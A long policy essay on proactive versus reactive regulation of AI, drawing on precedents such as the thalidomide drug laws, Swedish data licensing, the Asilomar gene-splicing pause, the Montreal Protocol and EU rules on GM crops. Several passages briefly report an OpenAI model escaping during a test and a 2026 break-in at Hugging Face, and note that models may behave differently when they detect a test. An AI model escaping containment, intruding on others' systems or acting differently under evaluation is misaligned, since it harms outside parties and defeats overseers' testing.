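Disasters also lead to rules designed for the previous accident. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (Nahle, 2026) calls the 1938 and 1962 drug laws examples of "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that made companies dependent on animal tests. A simple animal test would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. But thalidomide does not cause the same birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so a company testing only those species could have missed the danger. Congress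 removed the requirement for animal tests in 2022.

Nahle works for a group that opposes animal testing, and he gives little weight to cases in which such testing worked. Rabbits, for instance, develop birth defects from thalidomide. His example is still a good reason for a law to require evidence of safety without permanently specifying one test.

Kelsey's success supports the same conclusion, because the 1938 act let her ask for whatever evidence she thought was missing, even though it did not mention birth defects. A law that only banned diethylene glycol would have responded more directly to the elixir but would have done nothing about thalidomide.

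### Where AI resembles these cases

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 resembles the Morris worm. In both cases, software went beyond what its makers intended and broke into other people's computers, and prosecutors or private plaintiffs later went to court. The worm did not lead to general rules for safer software, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law in response to the Hugging Face break-in either. An incident without deaths may create too little political pressure for a major law, even if it is a good warning of something worse.

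The thalidomide trials suggest that AI laws that apply only to public release could fail to prevent harm during testing. The 1938 act controlled drug sales but not testing, and OpenAI's model likewise broke out during a test, before a release licence would have applied.

TSCA shows the risk of exempting existing products. A law that covered only future AI models would leave older ones in use indefinitely, and the EU has already created such an exemption for some hiring tools. Exemptions may matter less for AI than for chemicals, because customers often replace models within months but may use the same chemical for decades. But an exemption would matter a great deal for a dangerous model whose weights were public.

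An AI model is easier to recall than a medicine if the developer keeps it on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw it within minutes. The FDA needed weeks and most of its staff to find the elixir. But once a model's weights were public, recovering 98% of the copies, the share of the elixir that the FDA recovered, would achieve very little.

A drug regulator also has an easier job than an AI regulator in some ways. A medicine has a fixed composition and a limited number of approved uses, and a trial can compare patients who take it with patients who do not. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, its abilities depend on the tools it has, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. An AI regulator could copy the FDA's procedures and still know much less about what it was approving. It might also need to worry more about people outside the trial, such as victims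 of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

Kelsey delayed thalidomide for 14 months, during which doctors in Germany and Australia discovered that it caused birth defects. AI developers often release a model in many countries on the same day, so a national regulator may have no such foreign experience to learn from. Developers could provide that experience by releasing models in stages, but the stages might be too short to reveal harm. Thalidomide's effects took four years to identify, even though they were visible at birth.

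## Fields regulated before the harm: databases, gene splicing, embryo research and the ozone layer

In the 1970s and 1980s, governments and scientists set rules for several technologies before those technologies had done much harm, or before anyone had proved that they would. Some of the rules lasted, and others soon needed loosening, tightening or replacing.

### Databases when computers were few

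In the late 1960s, computers were large machines owned by government offices and big companies. The West German state of Hesse planned to combine its own records with those of its local authorities to help officials plan economic and social policy. *National Data Protection Laws before 1980* (2019) describes fears that citizens might lose their privacy and that the executive might come to know far more than parliament, upsetting the balance of power between them. On 7 October 1970 Hesse passed the world's first data-protection law, which covered only the state's own records.

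Sweden had more reason to worry than most countries, because it gave every resident an identity number and let anyone see most official records. In 1967 a member of parliament complained that a company had copied housing applicants' details onto a computer and offered them for sale. A census in October 1970 set off a fierce public debate. Critics warned that officials could combine ordinary details from separate files into a full picture of a person's life.

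The public seems to have been calmer than the newspapers. Ilshammar (2007), in *When Computers Became Dangerous*, cites a survey from that autumn by the census agency. Only 13% of people had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, although 35% thought the data might leak. In 1972 parliament refused to fund a central population register until a law protected privacy, and it passed the Data Act in 1973.

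From July 1973, anyone who wanted to keep personal data on a computer needed a licence from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. For example, a mail-order company that wanted to computerise its customer list had to apply and pay for the time the board spent on its case. The board considered what data the register would hold, where the data came from and how the people listed would probably feel about it. It refused permission if it expected "undue encroachment" on their privacy. Otherwise it set conditions on matters such as security, disclosure and deletion.

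Under Sweden's Data Act, as it stood in 1989, anyone who kept a register without permission could be fined or imprisoned for up to a year, according to the Data Inspection Board's translation, *The Data Act 1973* (1996). Registers that the government or parliament ordered were exempt, although fear of the state had been a major reason for the law.

The government estimated that Sweden had 4,000 such registers and would gain about 500 a year, reaching about 7,000 by 1979. *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (von Brunken, 1979) reports that the board had received about 20,000 applications by that spring. Some may have concerned the same register, but the board still had far more work than the government had forecast. In less than six years it had handled 18,000 applications, 65% of them by a simplified procedure and the other 6,300 by full review.

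Researchers complained about the delays and restrictions. The sociologist Carl-Gunnar Janson wanted pure research files to be exempt from licensing. In 1986 many Swedes were shocked to learn that Janson's project had been collecting records on about 15,000 people born in 1953, most of whom did not know.

The law also depended on applicants knowing in advance what a register would contain. In 1978 the board banned an electronic bulletin board because nobody could know what its users would write. It allowed the system a year later, on condition that users not discuss politics or religion. Palme (1998), in *Swedish Attempts to Regulate the Internet*, recalls that users ignored the condition and nobody tried to enforce it. He was a strong critic of the law, but the example shows how badly it suited computers used for conversation.

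In 1982 parliament limited full reviews mainly to sensitive registers, such as those with medical details or data taken from another register. Other applicants still needed a licence, but the board issued it without examining their plans. A 1993 inquiry, summarised by the Swedish government (1997), found that permits were still using up resources the board needed for inspections. A clear majority of the organisations that commented on the inquiry agreed. When the government proposed a new law, it called the 1973 act outdated and said nobody had defended it.

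The replacement law took effect in October 1998 and let people handle most personal data without a permit if they followed general rules. The government would have preferred to aim the law at misuse, since much of the data handling it covered was harmless, but an EU directive required the broader approach.

France legislated in 1978, when computing was still mostly for specialists. IBM released its first personal computer only in 1981, according to Vie publique, a French government publisher. In March 1974, *Le Monde* had revealed SAFARI, a secretly prepared plan to link government files through each person's identity number. Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté* that the government renamed the project and appointed a commission that worked in public. The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) found few existing violations of civil liberties but saw future risks.

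The French law required public bodies to obtain the opinion of a new independent regulator, the CNIL, before setting up most registers of personal data. Private companies generally only had to declare theirs. This gave the regulator less work than Sweden's original system, but France later dropped many of the formalities too.

The fears of the 1970s were partly justified. Governments and companies now combine personal records on a huge scale, and leaks are common. But people had mainly imagined a powerful state with a few enormous computers, and much of the later tracking came from advertisers and websites that did not yet exist. The Swedish act required approval for each register, which became impractical once every office had a computer. It also gave people the right to see the data held on them and required each register to keep to a stated purpose. These two rules did not depend on the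 number of computers, and both are also in the GDPR, the EU's current data-protection law.

### The pause in gene splicing

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. By 1973 other Californian researchers had found an easy way to move genes between species, and many laboratories could soon attempt similar work. Nobody had been hurt, and the likelihood of an accident was unknown.

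In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off the experiments that worried them most. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, and researchers appear to have respected it.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines.

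The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, required only ordinary good laboratory practice, while the highest, P4, required airlocks, sealed cabinets and a shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory, and the NIH banned a few kinds of experiment. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding, but private companies did not have to follow them.

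Researchers then tested the danger directly and found that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* did not readily settle in the human gut. In one experiment, published in 1979, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most gene-splicing experiments needed no special approval.

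Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to the kinds of experiment that Berg's group postponed. The precautions may have helped at first, but researchers have since done enormous numbers of these experiments under much looser rules, so the original fear was probably exaggerated. The rules also hindered research while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly to a British germ-warfare laboratory because copying the human insulin gene required P4 containment, the strictest level, and its experiment failed. The company Genentech succeeded that year with a synthetic gene, which the restrictions on human DNA did not cover.

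Asilomar's organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. Historians including Charles Weiner and Susan Wright have argued that the narrow agenda let scientists treat a political question as a technical one that they could settle themselves. The omission of weapons looks especially serious in hindsight, because Soviet scientists attended while their government was building a secret weapons programme that later used genetic engineering.

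A conference of biologists could hardly have stopped that programme. The narrow agenda also helped, because experiments could show whether a bacterium survived in the gut but not whether people should alter their descendants. A meeting that tried to settle both questions in four days might have produced no rules at all.

The public did get a say in one city: Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are based. In 1976 the city suspended the riskier experiments for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions.

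### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born after fertilisation in a laboratory. The technique also gave scientists human embryos to study, and British law had no rules on what they could do with them. In 1982 the government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to propose some.

The Warnock committee reported in 1984. It recommended that a new authority should license all research on human embryos, and that nobody should keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argue that it is not yet an individual. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to apply, such as a fixed number of days.

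The line was a compromise, and three of the 16 committee members opposed all research on embryos. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have effectively banned such research, but the bill ran out of time. Debate continued for several years, and scientists explained how the research could help infertile couples and prevent inherited diseases. The Commons then voted for research by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years, to keep an embryo beyond 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first.

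In the 1980s scientists could keep a human embryo alive for little more than a week, so the 14-day limit did not prevent any experiment that was then possible. The limit had been in force for almost 25 years before researchers came close to it. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and destroyed them to stay within the limit. Parliament had by then twice widened the purposes for which embryo research was allowed, to include work on stem cells and some mixtures of human and animal material, but it had not changed the 14-day limit.

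The feared harm from embryo research was mainly moral, so no experiment could show whether it was real. Some opponents predicted that research would move to older and older embryos, but in Britain it did not. The 14-day limit probably also protected the research, because scientists could study six-day embryos for decades without fearing a sudden ban.

In November 2024 Britain's licensing authority backed extending the 14-day limit on embryo research to 28 days, which would need an act of parliament. Scientists can also grow structures from stem cells that closely resemble embryos, but the current law was written for embryos and does not clearly cover them. A developer could similarly exploit a precise threshold in AI law by building a dangerous system that falls outside the definition.

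### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

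Forecasts of ozone loss were far from settled. The US National Academy of Sciences predicted in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, and in 1984 it lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. When 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, researchers were still working out what had caused the Antarctic loss. They published the decisive evidence that CFCs were responsible over the following months.

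The signatories agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, but that would not have been enough to stop the gases from building up in the air. For example, if the air holds 8 million tonnes of a gas that lasts about 100 years, roughly 80,000 tonnes break down each year. If factories cut their emissions from 400,000 tonnes a year to 200,000, the amount in the air still grows by 120,000 tonnes a year. Stopping the growth would require an 80% cut.

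The treaty made it easy to strengthen the cuts. Its members must review the controls at least every four years, with advice from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. By a two-thirds vote, they can speed up the cuts for a gas already on the list, and the decision binds every member without a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end most CFC use in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had ten more years and received money to help them switch. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join.

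Substitutes helped, although most were not ready in 1987. The largest producer, DuPont, had cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it when they seemed likely again. The treaty gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes. Governments made exceptions for uses that had no substitute, such as asthma inhalers. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members agreed to reduce those too.

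The feared harm was real. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances the Montreal Protocol controls, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born before 2101. This figure comes from a model of a world without the treaty, so it is uncertain, but nobody seriously disputes that the benefit is large.

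The Montreal Protocol was only partly proactive, because the ozone hole already existed when countries adopted it. But they acted before the cause was proven and before most of the expected illness had occurred.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Critics of early regulation often cite the EU's rules on genetically modified (GM) crops. The first, a 1990 directive, came four years before an American company put a GM tomato on sale. A company that wants to sell GM seed in the EU must submit a safety assessment for each new type, and national governments then vote on it. Shops must label most GM food.

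From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM products, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. Today European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize grown mostly in Spain. The maker of another insect-resistant maize applied for approval in 2001. The EU's food safety agency assessed the crop favourably, but 19 of the 28 national governments opposed it in 2014, and it never reached European farms.

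Most research has not confirmed the fears about health. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no good evidence that existing GM foods were riskier to eat than other food. Doing without GM crops may mean giving up considerable benefits. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that adopting GM crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut chemical pesticide use by 37%. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg argued in *Starved for Science* (2008) that African governments harmed their farmers by copying the European approach, because those farmers needed better crops far more than Europeans did.

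Defenders of the EU's rules have several good replies. The gains in Klümper and Qaim's study were larger in developing countries, so they overstate what a French or German farmer lost. Some ecological problems did appear elsewhere, including weeds that survive the herbicide farmers spray on GM crops. Genes can also spread to other plants, which is hard to undo. Many Europeans did not want GM food, particularly after the British government wrongly assured them during the "mad cow" crisis that beef was safe. Labels let them avoid GM food. The EU still imports large quantities of GM soya for animal feed, so it never shut the technology out completely.

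Companies passed the required tests for each crop and then lost the political votes or waited years for one, so the testing requirement was also not the main obstacle. A rule that a crop could go on sale once it met published standards would have been just as early and much less restrictive.

The rules have been slow to change. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they covered gene-edited plants, including many with changes that could have arisen naturally. In December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many of those plants from most of the rules.

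### Which features go with success

| | Databases (Sweden) | Gene splicing (US) | Embryo research (UK) | Ozone layer | GM crops (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence at the time** | Some trade in personal records | No known injuries | No embryo could survive 14 days in a laboratory | Sound theory, but the cause of the ozone hole unproven | No GM crops on sale |
| **Few actors** | Only at first | Only at first | Yes | Yes, the producers | Yes, the seed companies |
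| **Observable conduct** | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Available substitutes** | Paper files | Weakened bacteria | Younger embryos | Within a few years | Conventional seed |
| **Scheduled revision** | No | Continuing review | No | At least every four years | For each approval, every ten years |
| **Was the harm real?** | Partly | Apparently not | A moral question | Yes | Some ecological harm, little evidence of harm to health |
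| **What happened to the rule** | Replaced after 25 years | Relaxed after two and a half years | Limit unchanged since 1990 | Tightened repeatedly | Mostly unchanged, with little cultivation |

The gene-splicing, embryo and ozone rules are the clearest successes. When each rule began, only a few organisations could carry out the dangerous activity. Sweden's database licensing system was manageable in 1973 because few organisations could run databases, and it became unworkable once many could.

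Rules also worked better when outsiders could see whether people obeyed them. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that someone was releasing a banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. Swedish inspectors had no comparable way to detect an undeclared list of names on an office computer.

Substitutes reduced what people had to give up. Scheduled revision helped the NIH loosen its rules when the danger proved small, and helped the ozone treaty's members tighten theirs when it proved large. But it is not essential. The 14-day limit on embryo research lasted without it, probably because new data could not easily settle a moral question.

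GM crops had few suppliers and good substitutes, inspectors could observe the regulated conduct, and approvals expired. Yet regulation did poorly if its aim was to let safe crops through. These four features make a rule easier to enforce, whether or not the rule is good. Good substitutes may have made the outcome worse, because European governments could refuse GM crops with little loss that their voters would notice.

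### How frontier AI compares

Only about five laboratories now train frontier AI models, the most powerful ones, but that may change. If training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year, as Bengio and colleagues estimated, a model that costs $100 million to train today could cost about $1 million in five years. Requiring a licence for every AI product would soon repeat Sweden's experience. Licensing frontier models alone would avoid that problem, but only for models that remained expensive to build and whose weights stayed private.

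AI development is only partly observable. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, and they have no independent check like the air samples that exposed the illegal CFCs.

Whether substitutes exist depends on what a government restricts. A company barred from publishing a model's weights can still sell access to the model, and a model without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses can still do most office work. A company barred from building a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell, and it may fear that a rival will build the more capable model. Early rules are therefore more likely to last if they restrict particular dangerous abilities or ways of releasing a model than if they restrict progress in general.

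Scheduled revision is the one feature legislators can simply write into a law. It would matter a great deal for AI, because nobody knows whether the danger will prove smaller than first feared, as with gene splicing, or larger, as with CFCs.

The 1974 moratorium is the closest precedent for the 2023 call to pause AI, which no major developer followed. Berg's group asked researchers, most of whom worked at universities and depended on public money, to give up specific experiments. Genentech, the first company to build its business on gene splicing, was founded in 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most worked for public institutions, and that this was no longer true. Most frontier AI developers are companies that lose customers if they pause.

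### How much five cases can prove

People remember these famous cases partly because of how they turned out. An early rule that worked, or that prevented a useful invention, without attracting attention would be much harder to find. The review of 88 alleged false alarms had a similar weakness.

Coincidence could also explain some of the pattern. Suppose half of all early rules have a particular feature that makes no difference to success. The chance that three successful rules would all have it is one in eight. With four unrelated features of this kind, the chance that the three rules would share at least one is 1 − (7/8)^4, or 41%.

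People can also disagree about which rules succeeded. Someone who believes that an embryo is a person from fertilisation would count the 14-day limit as a failure, and someone who values a landscape without GM crops would count the EU's rules as a success. The gene-splicing rules look wise partly because the experiments turned out to be safe. If one of the bacteria had caused an epidemic in 1980, after the NIH relaxed its guidelines, historians would probably cite Asilomar as a warning against letting scientists regulate themselves.

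## The case for waiting and for preparing instead

Critics of early AI rules fear a repeat of Europe's experience with GM crops. Some would let companies release new technology freely and would deal with harm as it appears. Others would make hospitals, computer networks and public agencies harder to damage before a disaster happens, and would leave AI models mostly unrestricted.

### Benefits that nobody sees

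Adam Thierer argues for waiting. In the 2016 edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a new technology in advance. Voters rarely notice when early rules keep a company from building a product, because nobody can point to a product that was never built.

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars could take over a tenth of all driving and halve the deaths on those journeys, a rule that delayed them for a year would lead to 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2,000 more deaths. Nobody could tell those 2,000 people apart from other crash victims. But if a driverless car killed a pedestrian, newspapers would print the victim's name and ask which official had approved the car. Officials therefore have a reason to delay even a product that would save lives overall.

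The harm a rule prevents is just as hard to see. No American parent knows that Frances Kelsey's questions about thalidomide protected their own child, and researchers can estimate her effect only because other countries sold the drug.

Thierer also argues that people usually adapt to new technology through new habits and norms. Schools can respond to chatbots by having pupils write essays in class, but they would not learn to do this if a law kept chatbots from pupils. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation. Like other arguments for learning through use, this one does not extend to an engineered pandemic. Thierer accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary, provided a rigorous cost-benefit analysis supports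 it.

He has since proposed a moratorium on new AI regulation in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. A ten-year ban on regulation is itself an early decision made with little evidence. The House measure would also have blocked California's incident reports, which are one way to learn whether AI needs more regulation.

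### Broughel's test for a new rule

In *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the economist James Broughel sets out four steps for judging a proposed AI rule. The rule's supporters should prove that a problem exists, define a measurable goal, list several possible solutions, and rank those solutions. The list should include doing nothing, relying on existing law, and removing an older rule that causes the problem.

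To pass the first step, supporters must show more than a few alarming anecdotes. They must show a market failure, meaning that buyers and sellers acting freely leave people worse off than they need to be. They must also find its cause. For example, a facial recognition system might often misidentify people of one race because its training data contained too few of them. A rule that makes auditors correct each mistake would not fix the training data.

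Supporters of a licence for frontier AI can pass this step more easily than Broughel suggests, because harm to outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, is a standard market failure. The later steps are harder, because supporters would also have to show that a licence would work better than cheaper measures such as incident reports.

Broughel wants regulators to count the risks that a rule creates as well as those it reduces. He cites golden rice, a GM crop that provides vitamin A, and estimates that regulation delayed it by up to ten years while children died of vitamin deficiency. His point about trade-offs is sound, but regulation was not the only cause of delay. The first version of the rice, published in 2000, contained too little of the nutrient, and scientists did not develop a much richer version until 2005.

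He also compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets and growing wealth to help society cope with harm. He finds resilience better in four of eight scenarios and prevention clearly better in none, so he makes resilience the default. Counting scenarios is a poor way to choose, because one catastrophic scenario can matter more than four in which AI is harmless.

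Broughel does support strict rules for dangers that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. For example, he considers it reasonable to restrict access to AI software that would probably give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens. He and supporters of early rules therefore disagree largely about evidence. In 2023 he recommended waiting for AI risks to emerge, assuming that early signs would come before any catastrophe. The break-ins of 2026 are a plausible example of such signs.

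### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to reject strict controls on models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

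They argue that improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting the products widely used are separate stages that each take time. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected infections that doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand important decisions to AI only after it has proved reliable in less important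 ones.

If harm comes mainly from the way people use AI, and use spreads slowly, governments have time to respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. Relying on a few licensed suppliers would also create a single point of failure, since an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

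Narayanan and Kapoor support some regulation. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in May 2010, American regulators introduced new limits on trading, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to regulate other high-stakes uses of AI as those uses arise. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

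They do criticise laws that label a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. An insurer might use one AI system to reject claims and another to read scanned forms, and the second is far less dangerous. The final version of the EU's AI Act partly deals with this by exempting many systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

Figures on AI use mostly support the prediction of gradual change. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A year later, a follow-up survey put the figures at about 55% of adults and 5.7% of working hours, which is fast growth from a low base. In May 2026, US economic growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5%.

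AI's abilities have grown much faster than its use. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan acknowledged very rapid progress in software engineering and AI research, but defended the framework "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. By November he and two colleagues expected abilities to keep improving quickly and planned to measure progress towards self-improvement. They reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. This result is a good reason to doubt that those agents could do open-ended research alone, but it applies only to the models tested.

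Slow adoption also gives little protection against deliberate attacks. A company may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can start using a new model on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Their case against restrictions aimed at such attacks depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

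The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to fit into their account, because the 2025 essay treats risk as coming mainly from deployment, and OpenAI's model escaped during a test, before any customer could adopt it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that effects may arrive gradually at first but later depart from the pattern of earlier technologies. Slow adoption therefore gives legislators time to deal with job losses or unfair hiring software, but much less time for cyberattacks and laboratory accidents.

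The slow-adoption argument also weakens Thierer's. If businesses need ten years to make full use of the models they already have, they will lose very little from a three-month safety test of the newest one.

### What resilience means in practice

Resilience is a system's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build it before harm occurs, so their alternative to restricting models is also proactive.

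In cybersecurity, advocates of preparation propose using AI to search for weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which cannot afford the experts that technology companies employ. They would also pay outsiders who report flaws in more kinds of systems. Giving defenders powerful tools has a precedent. For years, programs that test software automatically have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Many of these programs were available for anyone to download, and they became standard tools for defence.

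Discovering software flaws faster with AI could make a hospital less safe unless the hospital also gets the staff to install patches faster. Suppose AI discovers a flaw in the hospital's software, the manufacturer issues a patch within a week, and the hospital takes six months to install it. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, and they then have almost six months to exploit it.

Biosecurity measures focus on the steps between knowing how to make a pathogen and making one. Companies that manufacture DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and governments can track access to hazardous materials. These checks need testing too. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins on a computer, and that screening software missed many of the new designs. They worked with suppliers to improve the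 software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

A government also needs staff who understand AI well enough to notice a new danger. *Radical Optionality* argues for building this expertise now, while nobody knows what future systems will be able to do. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a method for judging how vulnerable a country is to advanced AI and how well it could cope.

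Restrictions and resilience can work together. Suppose people make 20 attempts a year to create a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Withholding the newest model would stop half of these attempts, but only for the six months before an equally capable model with public weights appeared. Over five years, that would prevent five of 100 attempts. DNA screening that took a year to set up and then stopped 40% of attempts would prevent 32. The five attempts prevented by the restriction would all have happened before the screening was ready.

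Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this reasoning. They write that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest intervention. They reserve "extraordinary" for measures with some or all of three features: the government acts before there is evidence of harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

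By this standard, a licensing law passed by Congress is less extraordinary than the Commerce Department's shutdown of two Anthropic models under an export law. Both restrict a developer because of what other people might do, but Congress would at least have debated the law. The standard therefore also supports writing a clear law before an emergency.

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would keep expanding as AI improved. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) similarly examines whether each AI proposal targets the point where the risk arises. The Feinstein example also counts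 against the fear of expanding restrictions, because legislators narrowed a rule that began too broad.

Several of their "no regret" policies, such as incident reports, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements, are process rules like those in California's SB 53. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to restrict models as well.

Resilience also costs money. If taxpayers and hospitals pay for better defences, developers still have too little reason to avoid releasing a dangerous model. A fee on the largest developers could cover some of the cost.

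Governments may also fail to prepare. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the government's record so far as "underwhelming". In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still called resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI. A government that rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but does not fund it has chosen to wait.

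### What the GDPR cost

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, applies to almost every organisation that handles personal data in Europe. It took effect in May 2018, and economists have since measured some of its costs.

Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), they reported that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the number of new ones. Many of the departing apps had few users, so the fall in new apps may matter more, because nobody can tell in advance which app will become popular. If one new app in 1,000 becomes a hit, a fall from 100,000 new apps to 50,000 means 50 fewer hits. The economists used a model of the market to estimate that the law would eventually reduce users' benefits from apps by about a third.

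The store served the whole world, so the researchers had no similar group of apps unaffected by the GDPR for comparison. Google also tightened its technical requirements for new apps in August 2018, which may explain some of the fall. Most importantly, their estimate of users' benefits leaves out the value of privacy, so an app that disappeared because it secretly sold its users' locations still counts as a loss.

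Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital investment in technology companies in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. In the first version of their study, published in 2018, they found that after the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

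These figures cover only the law's first four months, when investors knew least about how regulators would enforce it. They may also exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose each region had 100 deals, and the law moved five from Europe to America. Europe would have lost 5% of its deals, but comparing its 95 deals with America's 105 would show a relative fall of almost 10%. Fewer deals are also not always a loss to society, because some of the companies that went unfunded might have made money by misusing personal data.

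The GDPR's costs are more relevant to broad AI laws than to narrow ones. The GDPR covers millions of organisations, whereas SB 53's main duties apply to a handful of developers. The closest equivalent to the GDPR among AI laws is the part of the EU's AI Act on high-risk uses, which has not yet taken effect.

Some direct evidence on AI restrictions comes from Italy, where people lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the national data-protection regulator objected to it. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. More people also used tools that get around internet blocks, so output probably recovered quickly because many of the programmers could avoid the ban.

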